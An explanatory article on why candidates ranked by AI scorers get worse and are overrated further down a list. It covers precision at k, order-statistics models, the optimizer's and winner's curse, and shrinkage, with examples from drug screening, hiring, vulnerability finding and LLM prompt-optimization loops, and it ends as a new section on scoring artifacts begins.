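# How the quality of AI-ranked candidates declines further down the list

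## What does it mean for a ranked list to run out of good candidates?

AI systems rank things so that people can check fewer of them. A model scores and sorts every document in an archive, every molecule in a chemical library or every applicant for a job, and people check the results from the top down. Checking a candidate takes far more time or money than scoring it, so people seldom get past the top of the list. Candidates usually get worse further down, and at some point the next one is no longer worth checking.

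Suppose a laboratory is looking for molecules that block a certain protein. It has a model's ranking of a million molecules and can test 50 a month, starting from the top. It tests ranks 1 to 50 in the first month and ranks 451 to 500 in the tenth. Reaching the bottom would take 20,000 months, or more than 1,600 years. Scoring the molecules is easier than testing them. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that launches calculations for an entire collection of molecules on a single request. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Liang, 2026) identifies the bottleneck as the number of compounds that a project can test, buy or synthesize first.

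The million molecules are the *pool*, and each one is a *candidate*. The *score* is the number the model sorts them by, here a predicted probability that the molecule works. *True quality* is how strongly the molecule blocks the protein when chemists measure it properly, and that measurement is the *verification*. A molecule that meets a chosen threshold is a *hit*. Liang sets the threshold at 7 on a logarithmic scale of potency, where each step up means that a tenth of the concentration has the same effect.

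Suppose that 1,000 of the million molecules would pass. The *base rate* is then 0.1%, and a laboratory that picked molecules at random could expect one hit in 20 months. With the model's ranking, it finds 20 hits in its first 50 tests. *Precision at 50*, the share of hits among the first 50 candidates, is 0.40. The laboratory's *hit rate*, the share of hits among the candidates it tested, is also 0.40 because it tested all 50. Chemists call precision divided by the base rate the enrichment factor, which is 400 here. *Recall*, the share of all the pool's hits found so far, is only 2%. A model has good *calibration* if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 10% of the molecules to which it gives 10% pass.

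### Why precision at k hides the decline

*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, explains that precision at k appeals for web search because what matters there is how many good results are on the first page. The measure is less suitable for someone who keeps going down the list, because it averages each new batch of results with all the earlier good ones.

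Suppose the laboratory reports a precision of 0.80 for the first 10 molecules, 0.40 for the first 50 and 0.24 for the first 100. That means 8 hits in the first 10, 20 in the first 50 and 24 in the first 100. Ranks 11 to 50 therefore contain 12 hits in 40 molecules, or 30%, and ranks 51 to 100 contain 4 in 50, or 8%. The chemists who pay to test ranks 51 to 100 in the second month get a third of the hits that the overall precision of 24% would lead them to expect.

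For any two ranks a and b, with a the smaller, the *precision in the rank band* from a + 1 to b is

(b × precision at b − a × precision at a) / (b − a).

The same subtraction works on published results. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a screening campaign by using a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, to rank 41,127 compounds that the US National Cancer Institute had already tested against HIV. Of these, 3.5% were active. Liang ranked 962 compounds, about half of them active, from a public benchmark called BACE, after excluding those whose core structure also occurred in the model's training data.

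| List | Ranks | Hits | Precision in the band | Precision at k, at the band's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented laboratory | 1–10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.80 |
| | 11–50 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| | 51–100 | 4 of 50 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 1–50 | 48 of 50 | 96% | 0.96 |
| | 51–200 | 124 of 150 | 83% | 0.86 |
| | 201–500 | 200 of 300 | 67% | 0.74 |
| Liang | 1–50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
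| | 51–100 | 39 of 50 | 78% | 0.89 |

At 50 tests a month, the HIV list would last the laboratory ten months, and two of every three tests in the last six months would still find a hit, about 19 times the base rate. This decline is gentle, but it probably makes the model look better than it is, because the model had trained on other compounds from the same collection. When Basu and Chakraborty had it rank compounds with unfamiliar core structures, its ranking got somewhat worse. The BACE list has such a high base rate that random picks would succeed half the time.

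A steep drop doesn't prove that a model is bad, because a better ranking puts more of the relevant documents near the top and leaves fewer further down. The textbook points out that if a collection holds only 8 relevant documents, even a perfect system can't exceed a precision of 0.4 at rank 20. All of that system's results in ranks 1 to 8 are relevant, and none are from rank 9 on.

### Where the top candidates go

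The laboratory gets poor results in the second month because it tested the best candidates in the first. It moved the 20 hits on to further development and crossed off the 30 failures. In other settings, a list can also lose candidates because someone else takes them.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants, with the order of hiring chosen at random. If both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets the second person on it. If each firm makes its own equally accurate ranking, the two may disagree about who is best. The later firm then still gets its first choice, who under the model's conditions is better on average than its second choice. Both firms can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgment, and still hire worse people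 overall than they did before.

Competition between firms also changes what a high rank is worth. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models the score as an applicant's chance of passing an interview, and assumes that an applicant with several offers picks one at random. If three firms interview someone with a score of 0.9, and their interviews always agree, each has a 0.3 chance of making the hire. A firm would have a 0.5 chance with an applicant who scores 0.5 and has no other interviews. A firm may do best to interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, and skip the second.

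Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, assume that better applicants are more likely to already have a job elsewhere. An applicant's availability is then mild evidence against them, which the ranking does not take into account.

So far, nothing has replaced the molecules the laboratory tests, but many pools refill. Suppose 100,000 new molecules of the same general quality join the library every month, and the model ranks them together with the leftovers. The laboratory still tests only 50 a month, so in the long run it tests the best 50 of every 100,000 arrivals, or the top 0.05%. In the original million, the top 0.05% ended at rank 500. The batches therefore get worse at first but then level off, whereas in a fixed pool they would keep getting worse. Once they level off, the weakest molecule in each batch scores about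 as high as the original number 500, and the others score higher.

Mathematicians treat these cases separately in their work on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) reviews "mortal" bandits, whose options expire, and "irrevocable" ones, whose options the player discards once selected. People can disagree about which kind of pool they have. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a post about 271 vulnerabilities that an AI model found in the Firefox browser, treats the pool as fixed: "The defects are finite". Its footnote adds that AI-assisted programming might make bugs more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

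A list can also run out of good candidates long before the pool it draws from does. On August 24, 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl's code and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, another AI system, from the company AISLE, had sent in 29 reports, and curl's maintainers accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) gives this account. Fort works for AISLE and has a product to sell, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year. Then, on November 5, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 more suspected vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*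 (Stenberg, 2026). Some of those may be in code written since August, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

Different tools find different candidates in the same pool. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. In six months, a language-model system found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer, a program that tests software with many generated inputs, found 37. Only a quarter of the specific bugs overlapped. Further experiments indicated that both tools could have found roughly 60% of the bugs, which still leaves many that only one tool could find.

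Even retraining part of a single model can move hits from deep in a ranked list to the top. *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) fine-tuned Boltz-2, which predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, on a little assay data and rescored the original model's top 5,000 compounds. The number of active compounds in the first 100 rose from about 11 to about 35, though the pool was the same. The invented laboratory is in a similar position after two months. Its last 50 tests found 4 hits, but 976 of the 1,000 hits remain unfound.

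### Three meanings of "less reliable"

People who complain that a ranking becomes unreliable further down may mean that the next candidate is worse, that its score misstates its quality, or that the order of nearby candidates is weak evidence of which is better.

How fast candidates get worse depends on the measure. In Liang's BACE list, the first 50 compounds are all hits, so the hit rate stays at 100% through rank 50. Average potency declines earlier, from 8.35 for ranks 1 to 10 to about 8.17 for ranks 11 to 50 and 7.58 for ranks 51 to 100, where the last two figures are calculated by subtraction. Because the scale is logarithmic, a typical compound in ranks 51 to 100 needs almost four times the concentration to have the same effect as one in ranks 11 to 50. Liang examines three failures, at ranks 52, 57 and 60. Two missed the threshold for a hit by less than a quarter of a point and the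 third was far weaker, but a laboratory that counts hits dismisses all three.

A misleading score is an error in the forecast, regardless of how good the candidate is. The main model in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) has a concordance index of 0.823, meaning that in about 82% of comparable pairs it gave the higher risk to the user who sought help sooner. Yet its probabilities were systematically too high, in a group where 12.1% of users went on to seek help. Readers of such studies often can't detect this problem. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models had a reported measure of how well they separate cases, but only 36% had one of calibration. The size of the error may also vary down a list, since the highest scores are prone to an additional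 inflation called the optimizer's curse, and low scores are hard to check.

How reliably a ranking orders neighboring items depends on how far apart their true values are. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, observe that extreme values tend to lie far apart while less extreme ones crowd together, so the same amount of noise disturbs the order of the crowded items but not of the leaders. They ranked universities by the number of papers their staff published in the journal *Nature*. One year of data was enough to be reasonably sure that Harvard ranked first. Fifteen years settled the top four and made the next ten or so fairly stable, but the ranks below that remained highly variable. In their theory, when true values follow a bell curve or something similar, the number of places one can trust, counting from the top, grows roughly with the fourth root of the data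 per item, so doubling that number takes about sixteen times as much data.

A list can have poor candidates without having inaccurate scores, and vice versa. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the molecule at rank 480 a 5% chance, and 5% of such molecules pass. The candidate is poor but its score is accurate, so the laboratory can plan on one hit in twenty tests. Now suppose the probabilities near that rank and above are doubled wherever possible without changing the order. The laboratory would test the same molecules in the same order and the same number would pass, but it would expect twice as many hits around rank 480 as it gets. This error is easy to fix, unlike a poor ranking. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) explains that recalibration that preserves the order of the candidates can correct their probabilities but cannot make the model any better at telling hits from failures.

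A meaningless order may do no harm. If every molecule from rank 451 to rank 500 actually has about the same chance of working and the same potential value, the chemists lose nothing by shuffling them, and may as well start with the ones that are cheapest to buy. The order does harm when a few excellent molecules sit among more than forty poor ones with nearly identical scores, because the chemists then have to test the whole band to find them.

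## How fast should true quality fall with rank?

A simple statistical model predicts the decline from the size of the pool, the spread of quality within it and the correlation between score and quality. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The model assumes that scores and quality both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Real pools depart from this, but understanding the normal case first makes the departures easier to understand.

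### From a score to an expected quality

In this example, 1,000 candidates have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The correlation between score and quality is 0.5. To put the scores on a common scale, we standardize them by subtracting the average score from each one and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

In the normal model, each candidate's quality is then

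quality = μ + ρσ × (standardized score) + remainder,

where μ is the average quality in the pool, σ is its standard deviation and ρ is the correlation. The remainder is everything about the candidate that the score misses. It averages zero and is independent of the score, so sorting by score leaves the remainders in random order. They therefore average zero at every rank, which gives

expected quality at rank r = μ + ρσ × (expected standardized score at rank r).

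Statisticians call the r-th value in a sorted sample an *order statistic*. The quality that belongs to the r-th score is its *concomitant*, because it accompanies the score when the list is sorted. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits the formula to H. A. David and Janos Galambos and uses it to speed up the kind of search that recommender systems make. Yang (1977), in *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics*, extended the theory to any joint distribution of score and quality.

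The expected standardized score at rank r, counting from the top of a pool of N, depends only on r and N. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact value as an integral:

N! / ((r − 1)! (N − r)!) × ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(r − 1) Φ(x)^(N − r) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of x. The integral averages every value x that the r-th score could take, weighting each by how likely it is that r − 1 scores lie above it and N − r below.

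Gunnar Blom published a convenient approximation in 1958:

Φ⁻¹((N − r + 0.625) / (N + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the curve back into a position on it. For rank 100 of 1,000, the share is 900.625 / 1,000.25, or about 0.900, and the position is 1.28. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.5 gives an expected quality of 0.64. The approximation is slightly low for the very top of a large pool, at 3.23 for the best of 1,000 when the exact value is 3.24. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a small correction by Elfving makes it more accurate for the top score in pools of about 50 or more.

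| Rank | Standardized score, pool of 1,000 | Expected quality | Drop in quality to the next rank | Standardized score, pool of 1,000,000 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.14 | 4.86 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.019 | 4.27 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.003 | 3.72 | 1.86 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 | 3.29 | 1.65 |

In the pool of 1,000, quality falls about fifty times as much from rank 1 to rank 2 as from rank 100 to rank 101, because extreme values are widely spaced, as Hall and Miller observed. Quality falls by 0.45 standard deviations from rank 1 to rank 10 and by 0.53 from rank 10 to rank 100, or about half a standard deviation for each tenfold increase in rank.

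Expected quality also falls more slowly than the scores do. Between ranks 1 and 100, the standardized score drops by almost 2, but expected quality drops by only about 1. The gap can be wider in raw units. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (Liu and Chamberlain, 2019) treats each score as the true quality plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.5 then means noise has three times the variance of quality, and the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2. They fall from about 6.5 at rank 1 to 2.6 at rank 100, four times as fast as expected quality. The top score also greatly overestimates that candidate's quality, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Overrating every candidate by the same amount changes neither the order nor the expected quality at any rank.

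As with precision at k, an average over the top of the list hides the decline. The first 100 candidates have an average expected quality of 0.88, but the expected quality of the 100th is only 0.64.

### Why a larger pool delays the decline

If the pool grows to a million candidates of the same general quality, with the same correlation, the candidate at rank 100 has an expected quality of 1.86, which is better than rank 1 in the smaller pool. About 600 candidates in the larger pool have a higher expected quality than the top-scored candidate of the 1,000.

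A candidate's expected quality depends almost entirely on the share of the pool ranked above it. Rank 100 is the cutoff for the top 10% of 1,000 candidates, but for the top 0.01% of a million. In the larger pool, expected quality doesn't fall to 0.64 until rank 100,000, which is also the 10% cutoff.

Enlarging the candidate pool improves the very top of the list less than the ranks below it. The highest of N standardized scores grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a thousandfold larger pool raises it by only half. The same increase in pool size raises expected quality by 0.81 at rank 1 and by 1.22 at rank 100. A large pool is therefore most useful to people who will check many candidates.

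Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, proves a related result for academics who may submit only K of their M manuscripts. If they rank their manuscripts correctly, writing another can't make the selected set worse, because the new one either misses the top K or displaces the weakest manuscript there. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of the top K is 1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)). For two submissions, that is 0.86 with 10 manuscripts and 0.985 with 100. The result still holds for expected quality when authors have only a noisy signal of quality, provided that expected quality never falls as the signal rises.

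That condition can fail at the top of an AI scorer's range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study "best-of-N" selection, in which an AI system writes N answers and returns the one that a reward model, a model trained to score another model's outputs, scores highest. They let Q(u) be the average true quality of an answer whose score is higher than a share u of the pool. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

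∫ Q(u) N u^(N − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

For rank r instead of rank 1, the weight on Q(u) becomes N! / ((r − 1)! (N − r)!) × u^(N − r) (1 − u)^(r − 1). This formula doesn't require normal distributions. If Q rises throughout, a larger pool improves quality at every rank. If Q falls near the top, a larger pool can make the first candidates worse, because more of them come from the region where higher scores mean lower quality.

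Whether that happens depends on how common very large scoring errors are. An extreme score can come from high quality, from a large error or from both. Gui and colleagues assume that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it, and work out which explanation wins as scores become more extreme:

- With normal errors, each further increase in error is less plausible than the last. Extreme scores point more and more strongly to high quality, and expected quality climbs toward the limit.
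- Laplace errors have thicker tails, and each further unit of error costs the same in plausibility. Expected quality levels off below the limit.
- With still heavier tails, an enormous error is eventually plausible for any candidate. Extreme scores stop carrying information, and expected quality returns to the pool average.

Even normal errors can do harm if they are largest for the worst candidates. Bad candidates with huge errors then fill the top of a very large list, and picking at random would be better than picking from the top. In one simulated case, the scorer still ordered about 83% of pairs correctly while best-of-N selection was failing. Such failures were rare with real reward models, and all occurred in code generation.

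A trial on a small pool is unlikely to reveal this problem. Suppose the scores fail only for the top 1 in 100,000 candidates. A bound from Gui and colleagues implies that this changes the expected quality of the top-ranked candidate in a pool of 1,000 by at most 1% of the possible range of quality. In a pool of a million, about ten candidates have faulty scores, and they take the top places. The gains in the table above therefore assume that a correlation measured on ordinary candidates also holds among the most extreme ones.

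The scorer's training data may set another limit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its choices between pairs of answers. They found that the gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the amount of optimization or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For best-of-N, the amount of optimization grows about as fast as the logarithm of N. While N is the limit, the gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of N, as in the normal model. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, adding candidates brings no further gain without more training data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

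### Weaker scorers, rare stars and scarce hits

A weaker correlation makes the decline gentler, but only because the top candidates are worse. At a correlation of 0.25, the expected qualities at ranks 1, 10 and 100 of the 1,000 candidates are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.32, half of what they were before. At 0.9, they are 2.9, 2.1 and 1.2. If the scores carry no information about quality, the expected quality at every rank is the pool average. So if the first hundred candidates are about equally good, the pool may be very rich, or the ranking may be nearly useless.

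Reducing the noise in the scores widens the gap between each rank's expected quality and the pool average by the same proportion. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (Liu, 2023) gives the example of a company whose projects differ in value by a standard deviation of 1. If the company cuts the error of its estimates from 0.5 to 0.4, the projects it selects are worth 3.8% more. The gain is small because the correlation between estimated and true value was already about 0.89.

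Quality itself may have heavy tails, with a few candidates far better than the rest. Liu cites analyses of 6,700 e-commerce experiments and 432 marketing experiments in which the measured effects had this shape. To see how heavy tails affect a ranked list, suppose that 990 of the 1,000 candidates are ordinary, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the other ten have a standard deviation of about 7.1. Both groups average 0. The noise is normal, the overall standard deviation of quality is still 1, and the correlation between quality and score is still 0.5.

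Expected quality is now about 10 at rank 1, 0.8 at rank 10 and 0.36 at rank 100, instead of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.64. The highest scores almost certainly belong to candidates from the wide group and mostly reflect true quality, while a merely good score usually belongs to an ordinary candidate whose score was raised by noise. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) describes an estimator for website experiments that similarly pulls small measured effects strongly toward zero and large ones much less. Two pools can thus have the same correlation and the same spread of quality, yet quality declines gradually in one and drops sharply within the first ten ranks in the other.

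The supply of good candidates may also run out. The table shows how many hits to expect in each part of the list under the normal model, assuming that exactly 20 of the 1,000 candidates, the best 2%, would pass verification.

| Correlation | Ranks 1–20 | Ranks 21–100 | Ranks 101–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the hits are below rank 100, but they are spread over 900 candidates, so only about 1 test in 84 would find one. A better scorer could move them up the list. With a correlation of 0.9, the first 100 tests find about 19 of the 20 hits, so reordering the rest can't help much. The hit rate after rank 100 is very low in both cases, so you need some knowledge of the total number of hits to tell whether the scorer is weak or the pool has few hits left.

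When the number of hits in the pool is fixed, earlier results also help predict later ones. If a team knows there are 20 hits and has found 19 of them, at most one of the remaining candidates can pass, however high their scores are.

### How often a lower-ranked candidate is better

The expected values form a smooth curve, but individual candidates scatter widely around it. In the normal model, the variance of quality at rank r is

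σ²(1 − ρ²) + σ²ρ² × (variance of the standardized score at rank r).

The first term is the variance of the remainder, which is the same at every rank (0.75 in the example). The second term reflects chance variation in the r-th score and is small in a large pool, about 0.03 at rank 1 and less than 0.001 at rank 100. Quality at a given rank therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 1 in the whole pool, so knowing a candidate's rank shifts the forecast but removes little of the uncertainty.

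As a result, the order is often wrong for individual pairs. In the pool of 1,000, the candidate at rank 10 is truly better than the one at rank 1 about 36% of the time. The candidate at rank 100 is better than the top one about 21% of the time, and the candidate at rank 500 about 10% of the time. In the pool of a million, where ranks 1 and 100 are closer in expected quality, rank 100 is better than rank 1 about 32% of the time. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that if two candidates are picked at random, the higher-scored one is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two thirds when the correlation ρ is 0.5.

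David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, studied the true quality rank of the candidate ranked r-th by score. In the example, the top-scored candidate is on average only about the 113th best of the 1,000, although half the time it is among the best 53 or so. The candidate ranked 100th by score is on average about the 314th best.

The top-scored candidate in a large pool is rarely the best one. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that scores must correlate with true quality at about 0.78 in a pool of 10, and 0.91 in a pool of 100, for the top-scored candidate to have a 50% chance of being the best. In a pool of a million, the top-scored candidate is almost never the best, even at a correlation of 0.95. This matters to someone who needs the single best candidate, but much less to someone who needs several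 good ones, because the average quality of the top candidates keeps rising as the pool grows.

The average quality of a batch is far more predictable than the quality of one candidate, because the variations in quality that the AI's scores don't predict largely cancel out. The candidate at rank 100 is often better than the one at rank 10, but the second 50 candidates have a higher average quality than the first 50 only about 4% of the time.

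## Why are the top candidates overrated, and can lower ones be better?

The candidate at the top of a list usually turns out to be worse than its score, even if the scorer is right on average. It ranked first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score was in its favor. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrates it with three options that are each worth 0. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects an average of 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that quotes a standard AI textbook.

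An unbiased estimate is right on average for an option you pick in advance, but too high on average for one you pick because its estimate is high.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's first figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them. In the table, the true values of the three options are evenly spaced.

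| Gap between neighboring options | Disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 figures match a different quantity, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. People who choose wrongly get less than that value, so their disappointment is greater. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the two quantities always differ by the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. At a gap of 1, the regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32.

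The *winner's curse* is an idea about auctions that Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in 1971, in a paper on competitive bidding for oil leases. Many bidders estimate the value of the same lease, and the highest bid wins. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, compares this with one judge choosing among many items. If a lease is worth the same to every bidder and they share any bias, their estimates differ only by chance errors, so the winner is always the bidder with the most optimistic error. A bidder who knows the exact value and bids it against nine others wins only when all nine estimate too low, about once in 500 auctions. A ranked list is different because the candidates themselves differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, and because a laboratory can be disappointed by its top candidate even without competitors.

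### Overrating at each rank

The previous section's pool of 1,000 candidates, where quality has a variance of 1 and the noise in the scores has a variance of 3, shows how this changes down a list. The share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is

b = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

This is the shrinkage factor. If m is the pool average, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of m + b(s − m). The expected excess of its score over its quality is therefore

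s − [m + b(s − m)] = (1 − b)(s − m).

In this pool, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average, so its score is about 3 points too high.

| Rank | Expected score | Expected quality | Expected excess of score over quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 901 | −2.6 | −0.64 | −1.9 |
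| 1,000 | −6.5 | −1.6 | −4.9 |

Both quality and overrating decline with rank. The top-ranked candidates have the most inflated scores, those in the middle are scored about right, and those at the bottom are underrated. These errors cancel over the whole pool, so a scorer can pass a test for overall bias and still be badly wrong about the few candidates people will check. A team that added up the scores of the top 100 candidates would expect a total quality of about 351 but get about 88.

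A larger pool makes the top candidate both better and more overrated. The best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.9 more than it is worth on average. The best of a million scores about 9.7 and is worth about 2.4, so the excess rises to 7.3. If 1,000 bidders in an auction valued a single lease with the same noise, the highest estimate would be 5.6 too high on average, a larger excess than for 1,000 different candidates.

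The team should still check the top candidate first, but expect a quality of 1.6, not 6.5. When the noise is the same for every candidate, shrinkage pulls all the scores toward the average by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. A candidate further down may well be better, but the team can't tell which one from the scores.

### When shrinkage changes the order

The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. The Bayesian correction starts from a *prior*, a description, made before seeing any scores, of how good candidates are likely to be. It then shrinks each score by its own factor, which is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the variance of that score's noise.

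Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Candidate A has an estimate of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 5, and candidate B has an estimate of 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1.

- A's factor is 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26, so its estimate shrinks to 2.6.
- B's factor is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so its estimate shrinks to 7.2.

B was second on the list but is clearly the better choice. An estimate of 10 would be very unusual in a pool like this, and would most likely be the result of a large error.

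A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The commenter generated these labels at random and got 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Ranked by label, the best box comes sixth, behind five boxes that each hold five fewer coins. Boxes with inexact labels also fill the bottom of the list. Arbuzov uses the same mechanism to explain why small units, such as small schools or hospitals, fill both ends of a ranking: their averages vary most by chance.

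The correction's weak point is the prior. Several commenters on the same post objected that nobody had said where it should come from, and that a bad prior would only replace one error with another. In the example with A and B, the result is fairly robust, since B overtakes A unless the prior's standard deviation is more than about 9.7 or its mean is more than about 7.2. A standard deviation that large makes an estimate of 10 unremarkable, and a mean that high makes it close to what one would expect anyway. If the two estimates were 10 and 4, A would stay ahead with a prior standard deviation of only about 3.9.

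A team can estimate much of the prior from the pool itself if the pool is large. If the team knows the noise variance, perhaps because it has scored some candidates twice, it can subtract that from the variance of the scores to get the variance of quality. In the pool of 1,000, the scores have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 3, which leaves 1 for quality. This doesn't work for a one-of-a-kind choice, and it gives only the spread of quality, not the shape of its tails. The tails matter at the top of a list, where scores need much less shrinkage if the pool has a few exceptional candidates than if quality follows a bell curve.

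### Does correcting the scores lead to better choices?

Correcting for the overrating of top candidates often only improves forecasts of their performance. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare a few versions of a product or policy, and found that the uncorrected averages were best for choosing a version. The best method for predicting the chosen version's performance depended on how much the versions differed. When they were equal or moderately different, cross-fitting was best. It uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected average was best again, because the right version nearly always won. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, and a manager may then be unable to tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

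In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied repeated selection. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on the other 600. With 256 test questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points.

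They found the same problem in GEPA, a published program that improves instructions in a similar way. With 16 questions, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of math problems, the scores implied a gain of 6.2 points, but the new version was 0.9 points worse than the old one.

Keeping only changes that seem to help adds to the winner's curse, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the error in measuring its effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. Even though the measurement is unbiased, if the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, accepted changes look about 7.6 points better than they are, on average. The same applies to any ranked list with a cutoff score.

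Shrinkage worked well within a single round. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over its round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor from the loop's records by subtracting the noise from the spread of the scores. The unadjusted scores overstated the winners' average lead by 5.0 points, and shrinkage brought the error within 0.6 points.

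Yet better estimates didn't produce better instructions. Over complete runs, none of the stricter acceptance rules tested, including a Bayesian one, beat simply keeping the highest-scoring candidate. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 new questions helped the reports most. It removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The curse can also survive in a model that passes the usual tests. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. By design, no assignment in the simulation could do better than a random one. Yet the standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate the results of decisions that nobody made, gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published studies of real systems had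 reported gains of 22% to 75%. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those studies developed estimates that don't depend on such a model, to establish its gains rigorously.

Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains can occur even if the model is accurate and well calibrated and a separately trained model does the evaluation. Machine-learning models pull uncertain predictions toward a default value, much as shrinkage does. The resulting errors are small in ordinary data but can be large in unusual cases, and an optimizer selects the cases where the errors are favorable. A second model trained on different data can make the same errors, because they come from the method, not chance.

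### Scoring artifacts

Shrinkage assumes that the error in a score is random noise of a known size. But some candidates rank high because a flaw in the scorer inflates their scores. These scoring artifacts are rare in the pool as a whole but concentrated at the top of the list.

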